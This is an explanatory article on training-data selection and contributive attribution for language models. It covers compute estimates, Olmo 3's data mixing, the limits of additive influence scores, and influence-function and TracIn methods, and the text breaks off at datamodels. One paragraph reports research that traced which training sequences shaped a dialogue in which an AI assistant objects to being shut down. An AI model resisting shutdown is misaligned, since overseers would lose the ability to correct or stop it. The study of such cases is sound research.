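# Selecting training data for language models and attributing model behaviour to training data

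## How language models are trained on data

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and almost everything it can do comes from the text its developers trained it on. Data selection means choosing that text so that the model does well at a stated goal. Training-data attribution means working out which parts of the training text made a trained model behave as it does. Both fields rely on a few quantities from ordinary training, mainly the loss and its gradient.

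Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the training of two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), down to the individual data sources. This detail makes Olmo 3 a convenient running example.

### Loss, gradients and checkpoints

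Before training starts, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a run of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training then compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, and a model that was certain and correct has a loss of zero. For a document of *n* tokens and a model with parameters θ, the loss is the sum

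$$L(x;\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1};\theta)$$

The text itself contains the answers the model is trained to predict, so nobody has to label it. Almost any document can therefore serve as training data, which is why there is so much to choose from.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, and each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. For a 7-billion-parameter model the list has 7 billion entries. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

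$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice, an optimizer such as Adam also rescales each entry of the gradient using a running record of earlier gradients. Developers compute each gradient over a batch of text. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a pretraining batch was 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, and the full run of 5.93 trillion tokens took roughly 1.4 million steps. A single sequence supplied 1/512 of the gradient for one of those 1.4 million steps. Its effect on the finished model is real but tiny, and every later step changed the same parameters again.

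A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved partway through training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses 20 checkpoints for each model in Pythia, an open model family, from step 0 to step 143,000, with 2 million tokens per step. Checkpoints let researchers compute a document's gradient at several points in training, which is useful because gradients in the middle of the run may differ from those at the end. A checkpoint's measured quality depends heavily on the learning rate, which is still high mid-run, so the Olmo 3 team judged its larger model's progress by averaging the parameters of four checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart.

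Developers evaluate a model on held-out examples, which are text or test questions that they kept out of training. The simplest measure is the loss on those examples. Accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, is closer to what people care about. But small models often score no better than chance on hard questions, and then developers can't use accuracy to distinguish a good dataset from a bad one. Ettinger and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring bits per byte, which is the model's loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. This measure falls smoothly as a model improves, even while the model still gets every question wrong.

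Held-out examples are a fair test only if the model has not trained on them. Copies of test questions circulate on the web, and a model trained on them will get scores that overstate its ability. For the later stages of Olmo 3's training, the team removed training examples that matched at least half of a test item's eight-token runs, with some allowance for stock phrases. The team also set aside four benchmarks until the base models were finished, to check whether months of decisions had overfitted the others.

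### Pretraining and instruction tuning

Developers train a model in stages, and the first, pretraining, uses nearly all the data. Olmo 3's pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. About 76% of the tokens are from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. The mix is not large by current standards, since Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, a model about the same size as the smaller Olmo 3, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025).

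An epoch is one complete pass over a training set. Olmo 3 was pretrained for a single epoch, but some documents appeared more than once because the team built repetition into the mix. Within each topic of web text, the team discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of the pool and repeated the best documents up to seven times. Returns diminish rapidly after a handful of repeats, which is one reason pretraining needs so much text.

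A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on pairs of an instruction and a good response. The model still learns by computing a loss and its gradient, but from much less data. The Olmo 3 team trained the reasoning version of the model on about 2.3 million such examples, going through them twice. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's training after the base model at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used in pretraining.

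Tuning sets can be far smaller still. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Olmo 3 7B received 51,200 training updates on worked examples with long chains of reasoning. A single pass over 51,200 different examples gave 13% accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while 16 passes over 3,200 examples gave 40%. Most of the gain seems to come from the model learning to finish its answers. It finished only 31% of them after the single pass, against 99% after the repeated passes, and accuracy among finished answers was about the same (43% and 41%). That last comparison is imperfect, because the answers finished after the single pass may have been to easier questions.

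There is also a difference in which tokens count. In pretraining the loss covers every token. In tuning, developers usually count only the response, since the aim is to produce good answers and not to imitate users' questions. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of data selection for instruction tuning, write the loss for one example as

$$L_i = -\sum_{j=t}^{|x_i|} \log P(x_{i(j)} \mid x_{i(<j)};\theta)$$

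where *t* marks the first token of the response. The model still has the instruction as context but incurs no loss for failing to predict it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) has both conventions in one pipeline: a 1-billion-parameter model learns from all tokens in pretraining, then from the assistant's tokens alone over 859,490 mathematics examples.

Counting only response tokens in the loss is a convention and may not always be the best choice. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, varied the weight on instruction tokens from zero upwards. When the training responses were short, a weight between 0.01 and 0.5 did better on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, and a weight near 1 did better on tests that call for long answers. Changing which tokens count also changes an example's gradient, which matters for attribution and selection.

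### What training costs

The usual unit of training cost is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A widely used rule puts the cost of training at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

with *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The six is easy to derive, and *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, does it for a single layer. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes two operations. The backward pass, which produces the gradient, needs two more to carry the error signal back through the layer and another two to work out how the layer's own parameters should change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, already used the same count.

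The rule leaves out some computation, notably part of what is needed to relate each token to the ones before it. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) reports that an itemized count for three Llama 2 models is 12% to 20% higher than the rule's estimate. The estimate is still close enough for comparing compute budgets.

Take the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens:

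$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.06 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Ettinger and colleagues report that this phase ran for about 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors and another 35 days on 1,024. That is about 977,000 processor-hours, which would cost just under $2 million at the $2 per processor-hour they assume.

The same arithmetic gives the compute needed to score data. Running a model on a document without computing a gradient takes only a forward pass, which *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) puts at 2 operations per parameter per token. Computing the document's gradient takes 6 operations per parameter per token, as much as training on it.

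### Choosing from a pool

The candidate pool is the full collection from which developers draw a training set. Olmo 3's pretraining pool held 9.31 trillion tokens in about 10 billion documents, and its developers drew a 5.93-trillion-token training mix from it. Scoring the whole pool with one forward pass of the 32-billion-parameter model itself would have taken about 6 × 10²³ operations, more than half the compute needed for pretraining. Computing gradients for the whole pool would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the compute for pretraining, because the pool is larger than the training set. Computing gradients for 45 billion tokens of tuning data would have taken less than 1% of the pretraining compute.

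Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* that pretraining needs selection methods that take little computation, while instruction tuning can use more demanding ones. For example, the Olmo 3 team's first round of filtering ran simple rules and small, fast classifiers over 252.6 billion web documents for about $11,300 in rented computing.

Albalak and colleagues point to a second difference, which is how clearly the goal of training can be specified. A developer tuning a model for one task can write down examples of success, but pretraining aims to produce a general-purpose model, and no short list of examples captures that. Selection methods that compare candidate data with a goal need a target set, a set of examples on which the model's loss or accuracy represents what the developer wants. For Olmo 3's pretraining mix, the target set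 was a suite of question-answering, mathematics and coding tasks, scored in bits per byte.

The best data mix depends on the target set, even when the tasks are as closely related as mathematics and coding. Ettinger and colleagues built one mix for the mathematics tasks and another for the coding tasks, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each. On mathematics, the model trained on the mathematics mix scored 0.586 bits per byte and the other model 0.619 (lower is better). On code, the model trained on the coding mix did better, with 0.481 against 0.497.

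The team could not train a full-sized model on every possible mix, so it used proxy models, small models that stand in for the large one while developers compare data. Each proxy had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens with a different blend of sources. The team measured every proxy on the target tasks, fitted a statistical model that predicts each task's score from the blend, and searched for the blend with the best predicted average. Its rule of thumb was five proxies for every category of data, so 24 web topics call for about 120. By the formula for training compute, 120 proxies take 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the number used to pretrain the large model. This method relies on the assumption that data which suit a very small model also suit one a thousand times larger. The team tested its mixes again at 1 billion parameters, which helps, but that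 is still far below the large model's 32 billion.

Researchers usually test whether data selection helped by comparing the selected data with a random baseline, a training set of the same size drawn at random from the same pool. Olmo 3 used the "natural distribution" as its baseline, in which each source appears in proportion to its share of the pool. With 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, the final mix beat the natural distribution by a wide margin on mathematics (0.617 bits per byte against 0.719) and code (0.489 against 0.592), and by much less on question answering (0.995 against 1.017).

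The random baseline can be harder to beat when the pool has already been filtered. Filtering and deduplication cut the Olmo 3 team's web pool from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion, so even a random sample from it was heavily selected. A method that beats random sampling from a raw web crawl may do little better than random sampling from a pool like this one.

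## Explaining a trained model and choosing its data are different questions

The Olmo 3 team's search for the best data mix was data selection in its most literal form. Albalak and colleagues define a selection method as a function that takes in a raw dataset and an objective and returns the dataset to train on. If *f*(*D*) is the loss on the target set after training on *D*, the aim is to find

$$D^{*} = \arg\min_{D \subseteq P,\; |D| \le k} f(D)$$

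where *P* is the candidate pool and *k* is the number of examples the developer can afford. In practice most methods have two parts, a utility function that gives each document a number and a mechanism that turns the numbers into a decision. For example, a developer might estimate the probability that each web page comes from Wikipedia and keep every page above 0.9. The utility function scores documents one at a time, whereas *f*(*D*) depends on the whole set, and a good deal can go wrong in between.

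Training-data attribution starts from a finished model. Someone has trained it on a set *T*, and it shows some behaviour, such as a high loss on one question. The task is to estimate how that behaviour would have differed if a stated part of *T* had been different. For a part *S*, which may be one example or a whole source, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, define the influence as

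$$\tau(S) = f(T \setminus S) - f(T)$$

Here *f* is again a loss, so a positive influence means the model does worse without *S*. When *S* is a single example, τ is its leave-one-out effect. Measuring this effect exactly takes a second training run without that example, so most attribution methods estimate it.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three changes a researcher might have in mind: removing a document, reweighting it and replacing the mixture. The effect of removal is the difference between two complete training runs, one with the document and one without. The effect of reweighting is the rate at which the behaviour changes as the document's weight rises slightly above 1. The effect of replacing the mixture is the difference between runs on two blends of sources, which the Olmo 3 team compared using proxy models. An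 estimate of one of these effects may be a poor guide to the others.

| | Data selection | Training-data attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A candidate pool, a goal and a budget | A training set, a trained model and a behaviour |
| What varies | The whole training set | One stated part of it, while the rest stays the same |
| Timing | Before training, or during it | Usually after training |
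| Success | A model trained on the chosen data beats one trained on a random sample | Predicted changes match those that retraining produces |

A method can meet either standard of success without meeting the other. For example, a text classifier can pick good data without estimating how any document affected a model, and an attribution method can perfectly predict the effect of every removal and still be a bad way to choose data.

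Selecting data with attribution scores also poses a timing problem. The scores describe a reference model, and Deng and colleagues point out that this model is ordinarily trained on the full pool, which selection should make unnecessary. Researchers get round this by scoring data with a proxy model that takes less compute, or by computing new scores during training. The problem is milder in fine-tuning, because the pretrained model already exists and tuning may not change it much.

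### What shaped an output and what supports it

In research on language models, "attribution" can also mean finding sources that support an answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this corroborative attribution, and calls the study of what shaped the answer contributive attribution.

Their running example is a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy fact sheet with the same figure corroborates the answer, whether or not the model trained on it. It would corroborate the same answer from any other model, because corroboration depends only on the content of the source and the answer.

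Contributive attribution identifies which training documents affected a particular model's behaviour. A document contributed if a model trained without it would have behaved differently. Researchers usually measure the difference as a change in loss, but Worledge and colleagues also propose comparing the meaning of the answers. Suppose the original model answers "3,475 kilometres". If a model trained without the document answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed, because the new answer is less precise. If it answers "3,475,000 metres", the document did not contribute by this measure, because the claim is the same, even though the loss on the original wording might have changed a lot.

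The two kinds of attribution can pick out different documents. Deng and colleagues describe an experiment on factual knowledge in which researchers removed training examples and retrained the model. Removing the examples ranked highest by TRAK, a gradient-based attribution method, hurt the model more than removing the examples that expressed the relevant facts. This mismatch seems to shrink as models improve. Only contributive attribution bears directly on data selection, so from here on "attribution" alone means the contributive kind.

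### A pool of four examples

A developer might have a pool of four training examples, A, A′, B and C, where A′ is an exact copy of A. A model trained on none of them has a loss of 10. Training on A, on A′ or on both lowers the loss by 4. B lowers it by 2 and C by 1. The developer can train on only two examples.

Training on the whole pool gives a loss of 10 − 4 − 2 − 1 = 3. Leave-one-out effects come from removing one example at a time and training again:

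| Example | Loss without it | Leave-one-out effect | Reduction when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| A′ | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A developer who keeps the two examples with the largest leave-one-out effects gets B and C, with a loss of 7. A developer who ranks examples by the value each has on its own gets A and A′, with a loss of 6. The best choice is A and B (or A′ and B), with a loss of 4.

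The six possible pairs have losses of 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, so a random pair has an expected loss of about 5.2. This is lower than the loss of the pair chosen by either ranking. The leave-one-out ranking picks the worst pair of all six.

None of these scores contains an estimation error. Removing A makes no difference while A′ is still there, so a developer who wants to know whether it is safe to delete A has the right answer. But the scores can't be used to decide whether to delete both copies. Deleting both would raise the loss from 3 to 7, even though each has an effect of zero on its own.

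Choosing one example at a time and rescoring the rest after each choice solves this particular problem. This method chooses A or its copy first. The other copy is then worth nothing and B is worth 2, so it chooses B second. But every choice needs a new round of scoring, and a pretraining pool has billions of documents.

### The case for selection as an application of attribution

Many researchers do select data with attribution scores, and the reasoning behind it is better than the toy pool might suggest. Deng and colleagues treat selection as an application of attribution, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

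1. The developer wants the dataset that minimises *f*(*D*) but cannot search for it directly. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from 100, and each one would need its own training run.
2. An influence score predicts how *f* would change if one example left the pool, without any retraining.
3. Effects add up. For two sets with no examples in common, τ(*S* ∪ *S*′) = τ(*S*) + τ(*S*′).
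4. The loss after discarding some examples is therefore the loss on the full pool plus the sum of their scores, so the developer should discard the lowest scorers and keep the top *k*.

If scores were exact and effects were exactly additive, keeping the top *k* would be optimal. Deng and colleagues make the weaker claim that selection needs effects to be roughly additive, or at least positively correlated, and they list additivity among the open problems.

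The argument also assumes that influence scores remain useful when much of the data is removed and when a new model is trained. Many scores describe the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, whereas selection may discard most of the pool. The scores also describe what an example did for an existing model, while the developer wants to know what it will do for the next one.

### Whether effects add up

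Attribution scores are often additive, meaning that a group's score is the sum of its examples' scores, because of how researchers compute them. An influence function, for example, uses gradients to estimate the effect of slightly changing an example's weight, and assumes that effect is linear. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that additivity comes from this approximation and that the true effects of retraining may not add up. If two near-duplicates each score highly, summing their scores counts the same benefit twice, although adding both to the training data helps little more than adding one.

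More accurate scores would not solve the problem. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied linear regression, where exact leave-one-out effects take little computation. It proved that ranking examples by these effects can select the wrong set when the goal is to find the examples whose removal together would change a prediction most.

One reason is amplification. Suppose the training data contain *c* copies of an example, each with leverage *h*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an example pulls the fitted line towards itself. Then

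$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h}$$

With four copies and a leverage of 0.2, the ratio is 16, whereas additivity would give 4. As with A and A′, the presence of each copy makes the others seem less important than they are. The opposite problem is cancellation, where removing two examples together changes the prediction less than removing just one of them, even though each has a positive effect alone. Hu and colleagues found that rescoring the remaining examples after each removal helped, including in neural networks, but this only partly solves the problem and takes more computation.

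Another approach averages an example's contribution over many possible training sets, so that its score no longer depends on which other examples happen to be present. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages over every subset the example could join, giving each subset size equal weight. In the toy pool, A contributes 4 if A′ is absent and nothing if A′ is present, which averages to 2. A, A′ and B then tie on 2, and C scores 1. This is an improvement, but a developer who broke the tie at random would still choose both copies a third of the time.

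The problem is more general than ties. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) give an example with three data owners and a test that covers three topics equally. If each owner has data on a different topic, any two of them together give an accuracy of 2/3. If owners 1 and 2 instead hold identical data on two of the topics, and owner 3 has data on the third, owners 1 and 2 together still give 2/3, but owners 1 and 3 give perfect accuracy. Every owner has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so nobody could tell from the values alone whether owner 3 is a better partner for owner 1 than owner 2 is.

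Wang and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any method that compares two datasets using only their Shapley values can do no better than guessing. They extend the result to leave-one-out effects. This is a worst-case result that covers every conceivable way accuracy could depend on data, and real training is more regular than that. They also prove that picking the *k* examples with the highest Shapley values is optimal when a pool contains *k* clean examples, the rest are bad, and swapping a bad example for a clean one never lowers accuracy. Additive scores therefore seem well suited to removing mislabelled or corrupted data, but much less suited to choosing among good documents that overlap.

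The distinction helps explain why published results on Shapley-based selection are mixed. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, note that accuracy on a validation set combines several tasks, such as recognising each class of image, and that a single score doesn't show which task an example helps with. The highest-scoring examples may therefore be duplicates or all come from one class. They instead score the data separately for each validation example and combine the scores with diminishing returns, so that data for a task already well covered count for less.

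Heo and colleagues instead add a penalty for overlap with the examples already chosen. They tested this on instruction-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, in a setting where selection by plain influence did worse than random. With the penalty, their method beat random selection and had the best results on five of seven tasks. They describe selection as finding the group of examples that most reduces the loss when added to the training data, which makes it a form of group attribution. This definition is correct, but under it the developer can no longer score each example once and sort the list, which was what made the original argument attractive.

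### Small changes and large ones

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example by extending the slope at the current weights in a straight line. Hu and colleagues show that in linear regression the true effect is this estimate divided by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the example's leverage. An example with a leverage of 0.5 therefore has twice the effect that the influence function predicts. Most examples in a large dataset have tiny leverage, so the error hardly matters for them. It is largest for unusual examples, which may be the ones whose ranking matters most.

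Removing many examples at once changes the training data much more than removing one, so the estimates might become very inaccurate. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tried to produce such errors in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. On each of five datasets, they trained a logistic regression classifier and built 1,700 groups of training examples, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. They chose many of the groups to be as disruptive as possible, for example by collecting examples with similar features or with strong influence in the same direction. They then retrained the classifier without each group in turn.

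The predicted effects were often far from the true ones, and usually too small. But they ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means identical ordering. This helps selection, which needs only the order. If influence underestimates every large effect by a similar factor, the same data still rank highest.

It is less clear how far this reassurance extends. Unlike a large language model, logistic regression has a single best solution for training to find. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the ordering does not hold, so the high correlations depend on some property of real datasets that their theory does not fully explain. Selection also often discards more than a quarter of the data, as Olmo 3's web filtering did, and a developer might keep only a tenth of an instruction-tuning set.

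### Past contribution and future value

Even a perfect account of how each document affected the last model might be a poor guide to choosing data for the next one. An ability may depend on documents that taught the model the basics, but more documents of the same kind may add very little once the model has learned them. Other documents may help only after the model has learned the prerequisites.

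*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a small network that learns the features of plants and animals. The network learns broad distinctions before fine ones. While it is learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" improves its predictions for "sparrow". Later, when it is learning to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" makes those predictions worse. The researchers confirmed the pattern by retraining without individual examples and tracking the losses over time. They also removed examples only during short windows of training, and the damage was greatest in the window where their estimate of influence had peaked.

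That network is tiny and its data are artificially tidy, so it shows that the sign of an example's influence can flip during training, but not how often this happens in a large model. Lee and colleagues also found abrupt changes in influence in language models, around the points where the models were known to learn particular structural patterns in text.

The order of the data also matters. An influence function computed on the finished model gives two identical documents the same score, even if one appeared at the start of training and the other near the end. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the effect of removing a document from the step at which the model was trained on it. The paper's derivation shows that a document loses influence when similar ones follow. If a model is trained on a text about quantum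 computing early on and then on many more, the first text has little influence on the final model. This is the same problem as with A and A′, except that the similar documents appear at different points in training.

They computed such scores for a version of Pythia with 410 million parameters. Average influence on the final model was high briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. They next trained the model on batches chosen by how closely the batch gradients matched those of the validation data. Choosing batches this way only in the two high-influence periods, which took up less than half of training, improved the model about as much as doing so throughout. Choosing them only in the opening period, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the improvement. These results come from one small model and one selection rule, but they suggest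 that the timing of selection can matter almost as much as which data is selected.

Matlin and colleagues propose a quantity that takes all of this into account, which they call conditional data value:

$$\Delta_f(a \mid \theta_t, w, B_t)$$

This is the change in a metric *f* caused by a change *a* to the data, given the current checkpoint θ*ₜ*, the current mixture *w* and the remaining training budget *Bₜ*. The toy pool shows most of these dependencies in simple form. Training on A′ lowers an untrained model's loss by 4 but has no effect on a model that has already trained on A. The budget matters too, because C belongs in the training set only if the budget allows three examples.

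Matlin and colleagues cite experiments on models of up to 9 billion parameters in which filtered web text worked better at first, but unfiltered text overtook it once training had repeated the filtered text too many times. A document that a developer should reject for a short training run may therefore be worth including in a long one. A fixed list of scores can't reflect this, but a developer can recompute the scores during training, which takes more computation.

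### Using attribution to find reusable properties

Despite these problems, Matlin and colleagues think attribution should steer pretraining. They think it is useful for explaining why certain documents helped. They agree that a document's past influence is different from its future value, and they do not recommend training on whichever documents were most influential last time.

A ranking covers only the documents that someone has scored, and it may go out of date before the training run ends. A property that the useful documents share stays useful for longer. Suppose attribution identified a set of documents that improved a model's reasoning, and closer study showed that they all contained step-by-step explanations. Developers could then train a classifier that needs little compute to recognise such text, and run it over any corpus without computing more gradients for attribution.

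This version of the argument avoids most of the objections to top-*k* selection. Developers don't have to assume that scores are additive, because they test the final criterion by training on the data it selects. Errors in the scores could still lead them to select for the wrong property, but the test should reveal that. Attribution may also find effects that other methods miss. If half the documents in a broad category help and half do harm, an experiment on the whole category shows no effect. Ordinary ideas of quality are not always reliable either, since selecting web text for its resemblance to a trusted corpus has sometimes worked no better than selecting at random.

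The weak point is the step from a set of influential documents to the right explanation. Documents can share a topic, a source, a layout and a set of stock phrases all at once, and any of these might be what the model learned from. Matlin and colleagues therefore separate five kinds of claim and set out what evidence each one needs:

| Question | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
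| Which data contributed? | An attribution estimate for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data will help in a later training decision |
| What might explain the contribution? | Inspection of content, wording and structure, along with rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the pattern that people see |
| Does the relationship predict unseen outcomes? | Predictions tested on evidence that played no part in forming them | Whether changing the training data has the predicted effect |
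| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and measures its effect on the target and on other abilities | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
| How do the data shape the model's computation? | A separately validated account that links data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data policy is best for the future |

Researchers can answer these two questions in either order. A developer can learn that a change to the data helps without knowing why, and a successful change does not confirm the theory that inspired it. For example, a developer might add step-by-step explanations to the training data and get a better model because those documents also happened to contain fewer errors.

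Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments. They say their position fails if criteria derived from attribution do not beat simpler selectors on new corpora with the same total compute, including the compute used to discover the criteria. The simpler selectors include text classifiers and methods based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

They also sketch a test in which researchers would look for a property in one pool of 10 billion tokens and turn it into a classifier or filter. The researchers would then use that tool to choose training data for a 1-billion-parameter model from a separate pool. Those testing rival methods would get the same total budget and could use whatever they didn't need for discovery to train longer or try more mixtures. The attribution-based criterion would win if it beat the best rival on unseen tasks without much loss in other abilities.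 Failure on two different target abilities would refute the position at that scale.

This standard is demanding, perhaps more so than the argument requires. The test counts all the work of discovering a reusable property against a single training run, even though later runs can use the property without repeating that work. A criterion that narrowly lost this comparison might still be worth finding for a developer who trains a new model every few months.

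## How attribution scores are computed

Measuring every leave-one-out effect in a tuning set of 100,000 examples would take 100,000 extra training runs, so researchers estimate the effects instead. They commonly use four families of methods, which have similar formulas but estimate different counterfactuals. Much of the dispute over whether attribution works arises because people compare the scores with different counterfactuals.

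### Influence functions

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Let *J*(θ) be the average loss over *n* training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. Now reduce the weight of one example *z* by a small amount ε, so that training minimises

$$J(\theta) - \varepsilon\, L(z;\theta)$$

With ε = 0 this is ordinary training, and with ε = 1/*n* the example is gone. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which means that ∇*J*(θ) = ε∇*L*(*z*;θ). Differentiating both sides with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

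$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = \nabla L(z;\hat\theta) \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)$$

Here *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of *J*. Multiplying by 1/*n* extends the slope as far as full removal, and a dot product with the gradient of the target loss *f* turns the change in parameters into a change in behaviour:

$$\tau(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z;\hat\theta)$$

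The inverse Hessian converts the gradient of the loss on *z* into an estimate of how far the parameters would move if *z* were removed. They barely move in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the other examples, but the same size of gradient moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat.

For example, a model with one parameter, θ, might be trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on each number *z* is ½(θ − *z*)², the best θ is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the estimated effect on θ of removing 10 is −6/4 = −1.5. Removing it actually lowers the mean to 2, a change of −2. As in the linear regressions of Hu and colleagues, the estimate equals the true change multiplied by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the leverage of the removed number, here 1/4.

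For a 7-billion-parameter model the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. The usual remedy for large models is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which simplifies the matrix in stages. Deng and colleagues explain the main ones in their survey:

1. Replace the Hessian with a related matrix built from products of gradients. This matrix has no negative curvature, and adding a small constant to its diagonal, known as damping, makes it safe to invert.
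2. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own smaller block.
3. Split each block in two. Within a layer, an example's gradient is the product of the layer's input and an error signal at its output. K-FAC, the basic version, treats these as independent and stores one matrix for each.
4. Correct the result by re-estimating the curvature along the directions that those two matrices define.

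A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Its full block would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two smaller matrices have 16.8 million each.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. Calculating a gradient for every training sequence still took a lot of compute, so they searched only a fraction of the pretraining data.

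One test case was a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential sequences shared short strings of words with the dialogue but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared few words with the dialogue but had related themes, such as a man trying to survive in a desert. This looks like real generalisation, although the evidence is the researchers' reading of the sequences, not a retraining test.

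### Tracing the training run

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which credits an example with what happened on the steps that used it. Suppose step *t* trains on *z* alone. The parameters move by −η∇*L*(*z*;θ*ₜ*), so the target loss falls by approximately η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these reductions. Keeping the parameters from every step is impractical, so in practice the sum runs over a few checkpoints *c*:

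$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{c} \eta_c\, \nabla f(\theta_c)^{\top} \nabla L(z;\theta_c)$$

The score is positive when a step that lowers the loss on *z* also lowers the target loss. With a single checkpoint, the formula is an influence function without the inverse Hessian.

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that TracIn keeps the training set fixed and measures change over time. The nearest counterfactual therefore compares a run that stops just before a given step with one that stops just after it. In the toy pool of A, A′, B and C, suppose training takes one example at a time in that order and each has its full effect at once. An exact trace gives A a score of 4 and its copy A′ a score of 0. Swapping the two copies swaps their scores, but both leave-one-out effects are zero in any order.

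A related method does estimate removal. SGD-influence, which Hara and colleagues proposed in 2019, drops *z* from the update at step *s* and follows the difference through every later step to the end of training at step *T*:

$$\tau_s(z) \approx \frac{\eta_s}{B}\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top} \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(z;\theta_s)$$

Here *B* is the batch size, *I* is the identity matrix, and each factor in the product describes how one later step shrinks or stretches the difference. The counterfactual is the same run, with the same starting point and data order, except that one update lacks *z*. The method needs a detailed record of the run, but it does not need an inverse Hessian or the assumption that training has converged.

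### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel comes from actual retraining. In *Datamodels* (2022), the researchers trained many models on random subsets of a dataset and recorded each model's output on a target example. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset *S*:

$$g(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$$

The fitting procedure pushes small weights to zero, so it needs fewer training runs. The weight β*ᵢ* is the attribution score of example *i*. If each subset contains half of the data, the score estimates the average effect of including *i* alongside a random half of the other examples.

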